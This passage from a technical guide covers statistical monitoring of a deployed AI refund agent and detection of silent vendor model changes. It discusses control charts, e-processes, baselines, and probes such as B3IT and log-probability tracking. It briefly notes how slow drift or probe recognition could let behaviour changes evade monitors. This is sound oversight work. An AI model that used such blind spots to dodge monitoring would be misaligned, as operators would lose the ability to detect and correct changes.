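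The ordinary version raises an alarm for any change, even a harmless change in the cases. Prinster and colleagues reweight the earlier data to allow for mild shifts in the inputs. In their example, a sepsis model is used on more young patients than before, but it already predicts their risk well, and the reweighting prevents an alarm. The method still raises an alarm if the inputs become too unfamiliar or if similar patients start to have different outcomes. It requires the outcome of every case, which is often a problem in medicine. The retailer always knows what the agent decided, so it could treat that decision as the outcome and test whether the agent now decides similar cases differently.

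### How these tests have performed on deployed AI

The University of California, San Francisco, uses an AI scribe that drafts clinical notes for doctors to edit. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested e-detectors on notes from its rheumatology department, written in the 60 days before and after a known model update. They compared each new note with 30 from before the update. Some of their detectors used a fixed measure of difference, while others learned from the notes so far what might have changed and bet on that change.

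The detectors that learned were substantially faster. One used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the notes, and these questions also showed that doctors were restructuring drafts and removing unnecessary text less often. Rheumatologists independently reported that the new drafts were better organised. The test covered one update whose date the researchers knew, so it can't show how often the method would find an unannounced one. The guarantee on false alarms is also only approximate when the comparison set is finite, although 30 notes were enough in the simulations.

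Li replaced the repeated test, which had failed badly, with an e-process. The method sets aside 200 items with human scores, and the judge rescores one of them after every five items of ordinary work. Those items never change, so a lasting change in the gap between the human and judge scores must come from the judge. The retailer could use the same test in its weekly check of the sorter.

The e-process raised a false alarm in 3% of the unchanged streams. Li then replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores. The e-process detected the replacement in 97% of streams from one data set and 83% from the other. Page–Hinkley, a variant of the CUSUM, was tuned to a 10% false-alarm rate and detected it in only 8% and 40%, respectively. But the e-process needed about 500 items to detect the replacement. When Li used only 50 human-scored items and rescored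 one after every 20 ordinary items, it detected the replacement 7% of the time.

When a measure requires human judgement, the cost of labels limits how quickly a change can be detected. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with many from a second language model to monitor a question-answering system. The system's error rate passed the acceptable level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for human labels alone. The gain was modest, and both alarms came more than 200 steps late.

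All these guarantees hold however often one looks, but only if the data meet certain assumptions. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that users adapt to earlier answers and that tools and documents feed results back into later work. The observations are therefore not independent, and their order matters, even when the model stays the same.

### Weekly cycles and extra variation

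The standard error of 1.55 points assumes that every case has the same 60% chance of a settlement, independently of the others. Real cases don't fit this assumption exactly. Suppose the agent settles 62% of cases on weekdays and 55% at weekends, because customers with complicated problems write when they are at home. The average is still 60%, but a normal weekend day is more than three standard errors below it. Even with 1,000 cases every day, the Shewhart chart would raise a false alarm on more than half of weekend days.

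A standard deviation calculated from the raw daily shares would include the weekly cycle and come to about 3.5 points, and the resulting limits of plus or minus 10.6 points would hide almost any change. The retailer should instead subtract the average for that day of the week from each day's share before calculating $z_t$, so that Saturdays are compared with Saturdays. A rolling baseline should cover whole weeks, such as 28 days, so that it always contains the same number of weekend days. For Christmas and sales, the retailer should compare the figures with the previous year's or note on the chart that they are unreliable.

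Variation can also exceed the formula with no regular cycle. When a courier loses a van full of parcels, dozens of similar cases arrive together. Suppose such events make the agent's underlying share vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 points. The total standard deviation is then

$$\sqrt{1.55^2 + 2^2} = 2.53 \text{ points}$$

Limits of 4.65 points either side now correspond to only 1.84 standard deviations, and false alarms come every 15 days instead of every 370. More cases would not solve this, because even with 10,000 a day, the binomial part would shrink to 0.49 points but the other 2 points would remain. The retailer should therefore estimate $\sigma$ from how much the share actually varied during the baseline, after removing the weekly cycle.

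That estimate has errors too. In an example from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, someone who estimates the mean and standard deviation from 100 observations has to raise the EWMA multiplier from 2.938 to 3.384 to be 90% sure of an average run length of at least 465. With only 28 days of data, the baseline average has a standard error of 0.29 points. If it is wrong by that much, the CUSUM raises a false alarm roughly every 200 days instead of every 465.

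Unusual days may also come in runs, because the courier's lost parcels produce complaints for a week. A CUSUM adds these days together as if each were independent evidence. Testing the chart on old data from a stable period will show whether such runs are common enough to matter.

### Many measures at once

An operator that follows all the advice on measuring volume and pattern will soon have dozens of charts. With 50 independent measures on three-sigma charts, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is

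$$1 - 0.9973^{50} = 12.6\%$$

or about one a week. Each chart still has a false alarm only once a year, but the person who receives the alerts sees all 50.

The Shewhart limits have to widen from three standard errors to about four to bring the total back to about one false alarm a year. A lasting shift of one standard error then takes more than two years to find, on average. For the CUSUM, raising $h$ from 5 to about 8.9 gives one false alarm every 465 days across all 50 charts, and the average delay in finding the same shift rises only from 10 days to 18. This is a strong reason to prefer a CUSUM when there are many measures.

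Measures are rarely independent. The shares of reads, refunds, messages and escalations add up to 100%, so if one rises another must fall, and a single change can set off several alarms. The retailer could set alarms on five or six measures and use the rest to investigate when an alarm goes off.

When several charts raise alarms together, the retailer may want to know how many of the alarms are false. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows why a long average run length is not enough to work this out. Even if no measure ever changes, the first alarm eventually comes, and every change reported at that moment is false.

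They propose limiting the expected proportion of false reports in relation to how long the monitoring lasts. Each of $K$ measures gets an e-detector, and the operator reports the $j$ largest if the smallest of those is at least

$$\frac{K}{j\,\alpha}$$

using the largest $j$ for which this is true. With 50 measures and $\alpha = 0.001$, a measure that changes alone must reach 50,000, but five that change together need only 10,000 each. Over 100 days of monitoring, at most 10% of the reported changes are false on average. The method allows the measures to depend on one another, provided each detector remains valid when the operator can see all the others. It asks for more evidence than a simple alarm that something has changed, so it makes most sense where each measure has a different owner who would have to act.

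### Fixed and rolling baselines

So far the baseline has been a fixed period. An operator can instead use a rolling baseline, such as the previous 28 days, which moves forward each day. The choice determines whether the operator can detect slow drift.

Suppose the agent's share creeps up by 0.05 points a day. The average of the previous 28 days is centred 14.5 days in the past, so it trails the current share by

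$$14.5 \times 0.05 = 0.7 \text{ points}$$

The gap between the share and its baseline is less than half a standard error, and it never grows because the baseline rises as fast as the share. Yet over a year the share climbs 18 points, from 60% to 78%. A three-sigma chart with this baseline would raise an alarm about every 170 days, which is hard to distinguish from occasional alarms due to chance. A CUSUM might do a little better, but its allowance of half a standard error offsets nearly the whole gap.

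With a fixed baseline, the CUSUM would raise an alarm after about a month, when the share had risen by roughly 1.5 points. ADWIN would also detect the rise eventually, because its window keeps growing until it finds a difference. If ADWIN started on the first day of the rise, it would report drift after about 85 days.

Rolling baselines also make small, sudden changes hard to detect. After a lasting jump of one standard error, the 28-day average starts moving toward the new level the next day and reaches it four weeks later. A three-sigma chart has only about a one-in-five chance of raising an alarm in that time. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that once the window contains only data from after the change, the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate. A CUSUM with a rolling baseline has the same limit, though it can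 accumulate evidence while the window is filling with data from after the change. The same weakness would let someone change an agent's behaviour unnoticed by doing it slowly enough.

The case for rolling baselines is that normal behaviour changes. Helm and colleagues simulated five agents that exchanged facts, some of which went out of date. Agents that updated their memories answered the changing questions far better than agents that did not, but this useful learning kept setting off alarms on a chart with fixed limits. Most of those alarms disappeared when the limits came from the latest 200 rounds. AWS's *Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* warns that a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous". It recommends collecting two to four weeks of data, then updating the baseline weekly for agents in active development and monthly or less often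 for stable ones.

That advice would suit an operator who only wants to hear about sudden changes. It would hide the 18-point rise. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can accept all legitimate change and also catch every slow attempt to exploit it. An operator can reduce the problem by keeping both baselines, because they answer different questions:

| | Rolling baseline | Fixed baseline |
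|---|---|---|
| Question | Has something changed in the past few weeks? | How far is the agent from the behaviour we approved? |
| Suitable rule | Shewhart chart | CUSUM or EWMA |
| Misses | Slow drift | Little, if the baseline is accurate |
| Typical false alarm | A holiday or a brief surge of cases | A harmless change that nobody has accepted yet |

When the fixed chart raises an alarm and the retailer decides the new behaviour is acceptable, a named person should reset the baseline and record the date and reason. If the baseline moves automatically, new behaviour becomes accepted without anyone noticing. The retailer should also keep the first baseline and compare the agent with it every quarter. Otherwise, six approved resets of two points each could add up to a 12-point change that nobody approved as a whole.

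A planned change of model also calls for new baseline data. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) replaced one small language model with another in a question-answering system that was meant to miss no more than 10% of correct answers. The system missed 16.4% with thresholds left over from the old model and 9.9% with thresholds based on the new model's scores.

After a reset, the operator can start the CUSUM at $h/2$ instead of zero, so that it signals sooner if the problem is still there. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this shortens the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard error from 10.4 to 6.4 days, but false alarms come every 430 days instead of every 465.

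A fixed baseline can mislead if the system was already getting worse or making mistakes during the period it covers. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied change detectors to long conversations with language models. The conversations meant to represent normal behaviour also got worse, starting with the first turn. For one of the quality measures, most versions of the detector had no threshold that kept false alarms to 5%. Before fixing a baseline, the retailer should check that the first and second halves of the baseline period look alike, and have people review a sample of the decisions in case the agent was already making mistakes.

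### Setting the threshold by cost

The software company SAS lists three ways to design a CUSUM: choosing the average run lengths, choosing the probabilities of error, or minimising cost. Most operators start with the first because published tables make it easy. The third takes more thought but relates the threshold to what the operator cares about. If $F$ is the cost of investigating a false alarm, $D$ the cost of each day that a real change goes unnoticed, and $n$ the number of real changes a year, the annual cost is approximately

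$$\frac{365}{\text{ARL}_0}\,F + n \cdot \text{ARL}_1 \cdot D$$

where $\text{ARL}_0$ is the average run length without a change and $\text{ARL}_1$ the average delay after one.

Suppose an investigation costs the retailer $600 and the agent has two lasting shifts a year, each of one standard error. If each shift leads to eight wrongly paid $50 refunds a day, $D$ is $400. If employees only have to answer a few more messages, $D$ might be $50.

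| CUSUM threshold $h$ | False alarms a year | Average delay | Annual cost, $D$ = $400 | Annual cost, $D$ = $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.2 | 6.4 days | $8,800 | $4,300 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 8.4 days | $8,000 | $2,100 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 10.4 days | $8,800 | $1,500 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 12.3 days | $10,000 | $1,400 |

The best threshold in the table is 4 for the expensive change and 6 for the cheap one, so wrongful payments and the length of the agent's messages should have different alarm settings. Rises and falls can also have different thresholds, because a rise in payments may cost money immediately while a fall only creates more work for employees.

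The cost of a missed change is usually a guess, but a moderate error matters little in this example. When $D$ is $400, thresholds of 3 and 5 each cost only about 10% more than the best one. The formula leaves out the loss of attention that frequent false alarms cause, which is a reason to prefer the higher of two thresholds that cost about the same.

### Testing the monitor with known changes

A chart that has raised no alarm for six months may mean that the agent is stable or that the monitor doesn't work. The retailer can find out by inserting a change into its own records. It takes several months of logs from a stable period, picks a random start date and, from that date on, relabels as settled 3.9% of the cases the agent had passed on. This raises the share of settled cases from 60% to about 61.55%. The retailer then runs the altered logs through the whole system, including the sorter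 and the dashboard, and counts the days until an alarm. Repeating this with several hundred start dates gives an average delay to compare with the ten days in the table. Running the unaltered logs shows how often false alarms occur in practice.

Testing a monitor on recorded data with a known change can show that it is nearly useless. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* replayed recorded sessions containing a known switch, with each detector's threshold set so that 5% of unchanged streams would raise an alarm. The best version detected the switch in only 6.7% of streams, barely above that false alarm rate. In another part of the study, the detector needed so much initial data that it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first planned change came at turn 34.

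When a monitor is tested on deliberately inserted changes, the size of those changes matters as much as the result. *Recursive Governance* (2026) tested a monitor on 17 simulated agents, seven of which had been altered. The monitor flagged all seven and none of the other ten. But the altered agents scored 3.3 to 8.3 times the alarm threshold, while the unaltered ones scored 0.6 to 0.9 times the threshold. Almost any reasonable rule would have separated the two groups, so the test provides little evidence about whether the monitor can detect subtle drift. With only ten unaltered agents, the absence of false alarms is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 26%.

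Artificial changes tend to be easier to detect than real ones. Li's e-process took a median of 120 items to detect an artificial drop in the judge's scores on one data set, but 498 to detect the actual change of model. An operator should therefore test the monitor with artificial changes of several sizes, including the smallest it would want to know about, and with real changes where it can. If the retailer still has logs from the week it raised the agent's payment limit from $200 to $300, it can check whether the monitor would have raised an alarm. The operator should repeat the tests whenever it changes the logging, the sorter or the baseline, because any of these changes can stop an alarm from working.

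## Finding out whether the vendor has changed the model

An alarm on the refund agent's chart doesn't show who caused the change. To find out whether the vendor did, the retailer can read the vendor's announcements and test the endpoint.

### What vendors announce

Vendors offer models under two kinds of name. A pinned name contains a date, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, and is supposed to refer to one fixed version. An alias refers to whichever version the vendor currently assigns to it. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the alias chat-latest appeared on 28 May 2026 and moved to a new version on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. If an operator had built a system on this alias when it appeared, the model would have changed three times in under five months without the operator editing anything. OpenAI recommends other names for production use.

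Recent models may not have dated names. OpenAI's list of accepted model names includes both a dated and an undated name for GPT-5.5, but lists the newer GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under undated names. An operator can't tell from an undated name whether the vendor intends to keep the model fixed.

A vendor can also change the system behind a model name without changing the name. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how both models encoded images and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. If the refund agent ran on one of these models and judged photographs of broken goods, its decisions could have changed that day. The retailer would have known only if someone read the changelog. A simple precaution is to check the vendor's changelog every day and mark each relevant entry on the monitoring charts.

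Vendors' formal notice periods mostly apply to model retirements. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, but preview models may get only two weeks. It makes exceptions for safety and compliance. On 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice that GPT-4.1 and two dated versions of GPT-4o would shut down on 14 January 2027, without explaining in the listing why the notice wasn't six months. Pinning a version therefore only delays a change of model.

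Companies that host other developers' open-weight models have often disclosed less. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. Only two disclosed techniques that would affect the output. Fireworks AI mentioned a form of caching, and Together AI mentioned quantisation.

### What a pinned version leaves open

A pinned model name fixes at most the weights, so the vendor can still change the inference software, the hardware, the safety filters or a hidden system prompt. GPT-6 Astra, for example, comes with a monitor that checks for signs of misalignment and can stop a conversation for review. If OpenAI made that monitor stricter, some of an agent's sessions would end early even though the model was the same.

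For some models, OpenAI returns a code called system_fingerprint with each answer, which it says identifies the configuration that produced the answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tested whether this code was a stable identifier. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same prompt to six model names, using the same settings and account, and collected 69,600 codes. Even the steadiest model, a version of GPT-4o pinned to May 2024, returned 37 different codes. The pinned version of GPT-4.1 returned 163, and the most common one appeared with only 8.4% of its answers.

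An alarm triggered by every new code would therefore be useless. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the code represents, so these figures don't show that the weights changed. The codes did show which version an alias pointed to, since the plain name gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 version. But OpenAI now lists the field containing the code as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer Responses API.

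Neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53, as Ristea and Mavroudis describe them, requires vendors to tell each customer about each change. They describe the EU act as requiring vendors to document their models and, for high-risk uses and models with systemic risk, to assess risks and demonstrate compliance through continued auditing. They read SB 53 as requiring vendors to disclose and justify any "substantial modification", but a vendor could argue that new chips or lower numerical precision are not substantial. An operator that needs notice of each change should ask for it in its contract and list what counts as a change: the weights and their precision, the system prompt, the safety filters, the inference software and the default settings.

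In principle, a vendor could provide a technical guarantee by running the model in a protected part of the hardware that signs each answer and ties it to the exact weights and settings. Ristea and Mavroudis propose this as one solution but acknowledge that the necessary key management doesn't yet exist for AI systems. An operator that needs fixed weights today can run an open-weight model on its own computers.

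### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known study of changes in a vendor's model is from 2023, when many users suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same tasks. Some of the differences for GPT-4 were very large:

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
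| Says correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Answers a question from an opinion survey | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answers a sensitive question directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Writes code that works as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Writes code that works once extra text is removed | 52% | 70% |

The last two rows show how a change in behaviour can look like a loss of ability. The June version wrote better code but put formatting marks around it, so a program that ran the output directly would have failed.

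*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* made the same objection to the result on prime numbers. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. The critics tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that neither version could do the task and that only the guess had changed.

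Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and the March version still scored 84%. The choice of numbers may explain the disagreement. Chen and colleagues sampled at random from all composites, many of which are even or end in 5, whereas the critics had removed every number with a factor below 30. The March version could apparently recognize the easy composites but not the hard ones. An operator's own tests should also include cases with different right answers, because otherwise they can't distinguish a loss of skill from a shift in the model's default guess.

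The study also measured how much answers varied without a version change, by running the opinion survey twice on each version of GPT-3.5. Between runs, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, compared with 27% between the two versions. The repeated runs were needed to estimate how much of that 27% was due to chance.

OpenAI had openly labelled the March and June versions, so the study shows what an upgrade can do but isn't evidence of silent updates. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a closer example, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through an alias that OpenAI can point to updated versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests.

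### Comparing samples of text

An operator can test whether the model's answers still come from the same distribution, rather than measure its skill at particular tasks. The operator sends a fixed set of prompts, called probes, and compares the answers with a stored sample of earlier ones. Gao and colleagues call this model equality testing.

Their test relies on a simple measure of similarity, $k$, based on how many positions in two answers contain the same token or character. If nothing has changed, an old answer should resemble a new answer as much as it resembles another old one. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) checks this:

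$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}(\text{old},\text{old}) + \bar{k}(\text{new},\text{new}) - 2\,\bar{k}(\text{old},\text{new})$$

Each term is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. Suppose two old answers match at 8% of positions on average, and so do two new ones, but an old and a new answer match at only 6.5%. The MMD is then 0.08 + 0.08 − 2 × 0.065 = 0.03. To find out whether chance could produce such a value, the operator pools the old and new answers, splits them at random repeatedly, and compares the original MMD with the MMDs from these splits. This is called a permutation test, and it can also be used with PSI or chi-squared.

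With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected changes such as quantisation and watermarking with a median probability of 77.4%. It also detected further training more than half the time after a single pass through the new data, even when that data was code and the prompts were passages from Wikipedia. Retraining a model for one purpose usually affects its other output, so the prompts don't have to resemble the operator's own work.

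Gao and colleagues then compared 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models with the weights that Meta had published. The test flagged 11 of them and cost less than $1 per audit. One company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

Other researchers have found the test less reliable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test rarely detected quantisation in a smaller model, and that different inference software could produce a large MMD between two copies of the same model. In *AgentProv* (2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues added hidden system prompts to five models without changing their weights, and the test reported a difference in ten of 15 trials. A system prompt containing only a space was enough to produce a difference for three of the models.

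Whether these are false alarms depends on the purpose of the test. They are false alarms for someone who wants to accuse a vendor of substituting a cheaper model. The retailer, however, would probably want to know if its vendor had added a system prompt, so for the retailer they are correct detections of a change that may not matter.

An operator can check for hidden prompts more directly by counting tokens. Vendors report how many input tokens they charged for, so if a fixed probe that used to be billed as 12 tokens is now billed as 37, something has added text to it. Wang and colleagues compared the reported numbers with their own counts for 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many vendors' models, and found that 44% of the endpoints did not match the model's official format.

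### Reading the probabilities of the first token

Comparing text is expensive because each answer reveals little about the probabilities behind it. Some vendors return those probabilities as logarithms, usually for the five to 20 most likely tokens. Chauvin and colleagues used them in the hourly monitoring that found 37 suspected changes. In their method, log-probability tracking, each query sends only the letter "x" and requests one token of output.

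They collect $N$ responses from each period and average the log probability of each token. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the two periods over all $n$ tokens that appeared:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Suppose three tokens appear, and their averages were −0.40, −1.60 and −3.00 last month and are −0.55, −1.30 and −3.15 now. The averages differ by 0.15, 0.30 and 0.15, so $S$ is 0.20. If a token is missing from one response, the method gives it the lowest value in that response. A permutation test on ten responses from each period shows whether 0.20 is unusual. If six of 1,000 random splits produce an $S$ of at least 0.20, the p-value is 0.006.

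Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change the method can detect. They made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models, 290 in total, by training the model further, adding random noise to its weights, or pruning it, which sets some weights to zero. The alterations range from drastic to tiny, such as a single step of training on one conversation.

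| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice questions on algebra | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The AUC is the probability that a comparison with an altered model scores higher than a comparison between two samples from the same model, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The advantage over the algebra questions is uncertain because the two confidence intervals overlap, but the difference in cost is clear. The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one reading an hour, so collecting ten new readings for a test takes ten hours.

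All three methods were poor at detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of further training that takes little compute, adds a small set of new weights and changes the model very little. Log-probability tracking could usually detect a single step of ordinary training.

The rule for the 189 real endpoints had to be much stricter, because an hourly test at the 5% level would give about 438 false alarms a year on each endpoint. The researchers compared each set of 24 hourly readings with the next 24. They flagged a change only when $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1.0 means that the typical token's probability had risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. This rule would not have flagged the 0.20 in the example, so changes that small could have gone unnoticed.

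The rate of suspected changes varied between companies, from 2.2 per endpoint per year at Fireworks to none at OpenAI, with an average of 0.86. Chauvin and colleagues observed 19 OpenAI endpoints for a combined 6.9 years, and finding no changes in that time is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 per endpoint per year. They also flagged a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure, so a result for one host doesn't necessarily apply to the same model elsewhere. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might have expected the most stability.

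The method's main weakness is that it needs log probabilities, which vendors can stop providing. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned them. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, which makes each probe more expensive.

### Inputs on which two tokens nearly tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, ICML, 2026) describes a method called B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), which achieved similar sensitivity without log probabilities. B3IT searches for inputs on which the model's two highest-scoring tokens are almost exactly tied.

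Ties are useful because they make small updates easy to detect at a low temperature. If two tokens have equal scores, each comes up half the time. Suppose a small update then raises the first token's score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises to only 51.2%, and an operator would need thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99.3%, and a handful of answers is enough. If the first token had started with a lead of 1, it would come up every time at the low temperature both before and after the update.

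The researchers prove a general version of this result. For two tokens, the strength of the evidence in each answer is proportional to

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{T^2}\,d^2$$

where $p$ is the probability of the first token, $T$ the temperature and $d$ the amount by which the update moves the gap between the scores. At a tie, $p(1-p)$ stays at one quarter, so the evidence grows without limit as $T$ falls. Without a tie, $p(1-p)$ shrinks towards zero much faster than $T^2$ does, and the evidence disappears.

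Exact ties are common in practice, though in theory they should almost never happen. This is probably because computers round the scores and answers vary slightly with the server's load. B3IT sends many very short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It samples each of these border inputs 50 times as a reference. After that, it sends five of them three times each and measures how far the mix of answers has moved from the reference.

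Three answers to a single input are weak evidence, because if the model is equally likely to give either of two answers, all three will match a quarter of the time by chance. With five such inputs, the chance that all three answers match on every input is about one in 1,000, if the answers are independent.

On an expanded version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year. The best version of model equality testing reached 0.61 for the same money and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. When the change was a single step of training, B3IT's AUC was 0.87.

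Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues also looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one on 78% of the endpoints. All of these endpoints were cheap, with an average price of at most $0.50 per million tokens, so the figure may not hold for the most capable models.

Their field test used an earlier set of 93 endpoints, 53 of which had border inputs. The researchers probed those 53 once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Public information directly confirmed one of the eight. Together AI had given notice, only in its changelog, that it now sent requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Hourly monitoring would have cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

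Border inputs are specific to each model and may stop being ties once the model changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) points out that an operator may then have to search for new ones, and it uses a fixed set of ordinary prompts for every endpoint instead. The search cost less than half a cent per endpoint in the field test, but the monitor has no baseline until the search is finished.

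### Which methods work on reasoning models

The two cheapest methods depend on settings that some of the newest models no longer offer. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra doesn't return log probabilities, accept a custom temperature or let users turn off its reasoning, so neither log-probability tracking nor the published version of B3IT works on it.

B3IT can still work on some other reasoning models. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues first tried to turn reasoning off. Where that failed, they capped the reasoning at a short length and looked at its first word. They could not use the method on two Amazon endpoints because the vendor hid the reasoning.

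Tests of finished output can be used more widely. Model equality testing needs only the final text, though the operator pays for the reasoning behind each answer. Operators can also compare the text's style. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) measured features such as vocabulary and emotional tone and used a standard statistical test to tell models apart. They generated thousands of reviews and news items for each model and mostly tested older OpenAI models, so their results provide little evidence about small updates to current ones.

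For agents, the choice of tool may be a better signal of a model change than the text. The test by Wang and colleagues gives a model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and records which one it calls. The test does this 50 times for each of 20 tasks, then uses a permutation test to compare the choices with those of a reference model. These 1,000 requests cost less than $1. The test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open-weight models and all 36 pairs among nine OpenAI models. In the 15 trials with added system prompts, it gave one false alarm, compared with ten for model equality testing.

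That stability helps identify a model but is a drawback for an operator, since a new system prompt can change how an agent behaves. The researchers also didn't try the test on changes as small as those in TinyChange.

| Method | What the operator needs | Cost | Sensitivity in tests | Use on reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of the first token | $0.14 a year | AUC 0.915; single training steps | Only where the vendor returns them |
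| B3IT | Output tokens at a temperature near zero | $2.20 a year | AUC 0.90; single training steps | Only if reasoning is off or visible |
| Model equality testing | Samples of text | $146 a year | AUC 0.670; better on larger changes | Yes, at a higher cost |
| Tool-choice test | Tool calls and a reference sample | Under $1 per test | Separates different models; small updates untested | Yes, if the model can call tools |

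The AUC for B3IT comes from a different set of models and variants, so the gap between 0.90 and 0.915 means little. The yearly costs are for hourly readings at GPT-4.1's prices.

If the model is open-weight, the operator can also run a copy on their own computer and compare the endpoint's answers with the copy's probabilities, using the rank-based test described in *DiFR* (2025). The test can't work for models such as GPT-6 Astra, whose weights only the vendor has.

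### What a detected change means

None of these tests can distinguish new weights from new chips or inference software. If several of a vendor's models change on the same day, a change to shared software or hardware is a likely explanation, but only the vendor can confirm it. The tests also detect trivial changes. On one endpoint in the study by Chauvin and colleagues, the first token changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the software that splits text into tokens.

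The size of a change also poorly predicts its effect on the agent's behavior. When Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on programming tasks, the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation. A large shift in the response to "x" might leave every refund decision unchanged, and a small one might come from an update that made the model slightly more likely to grant refunds.

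A probe sent straight to the endpoint can't detect a change in the harness. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI changed a default in its Agents API, the service that runs agents for its customers. The harness now shortens an agent's earlier context in the background while the agent keeps working. An operator that sent "x" to the underlying model would not have detected this change. To check the harness, the operator has to send a test case through the complete agent.

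First-token probes also miss changes that appear only later in an answer, such as a setting that makes the model stop sooner. They can miss a change the vendor has made for only some users or regions, so the probes should use the same account, region and service tier as the agent. The vendor could also recognise probes and treat them differently from ordinary requests.

### Using a cheap probe to trigger a test of behaviour

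Chauvin and colleagues suggest running their method often and investigating further only when it detects a change. For the refund agent, a program could send "x" every hour and compare each day's readings with those from the day before. It could also feed the readings into a CUSUM to catch gradual change. An alarm would start a more expensive test that measures how the model handles refund cases.

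That test could adapt the method of Wang and colleagues. The retailer invents 20 refund cases and sends each one to the model 50 times, with the agent's real instructions and tool definitions. No tools are connected, so no refunds are paid. The retailer records whether the model chooses to pay, refuse, look something up or escalate, and compares the share of each choice with the last run.

Most of the cases should be close calls that the model sometimes pays and sometimes escalates. Like border inputs, these are sensitive to small updates, after which the model will probably still pay a case it always paid before. The set should also include a few clear cases, because a change in those would be more serious. With 1,000 answers in each run, the difference in the share of escalations between two runs has a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points, so a shift of five points would stand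 out.

If each request uses 3,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, a run of the behavioural test costs about $9 at OpenAI's standard prices for GPT-6.1 Sol. Daily runs would cost about $3,300 a year, while monthly runs plus one after each of two alarms would cost $126 a year. The monthly runs are necessary because the cheap probe can miss changes that affect behaviour. If the model supports neither of the cheap methods, the retailer can run the behavioural test every week for about $470 a year.

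When the probe raises an alarm but the behavioural test finds no difference, the retailer should record the date, start a new reference sample for the probe and leave the agent running. When both show a change, the retailer knows roughly when it happened and which decisions changed, and can replay stored cases to look for the cause. If the agent's activity volume has drifted but neither test finds a change, the retailer should first check its cases, instructions, stored memory and harness.

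## Tracing a change to its cause and responding

Suppose the refund agent's activity volume climbs from 60% to 75% in November and the CUSUM raises an alarm. Even if an endpoint probe detected a change in the model the same week, the timing could be a coincidence. The retailer should first rule out whatever explanations are easiest to check, starting with its own records.

### From the alarm to a suspect

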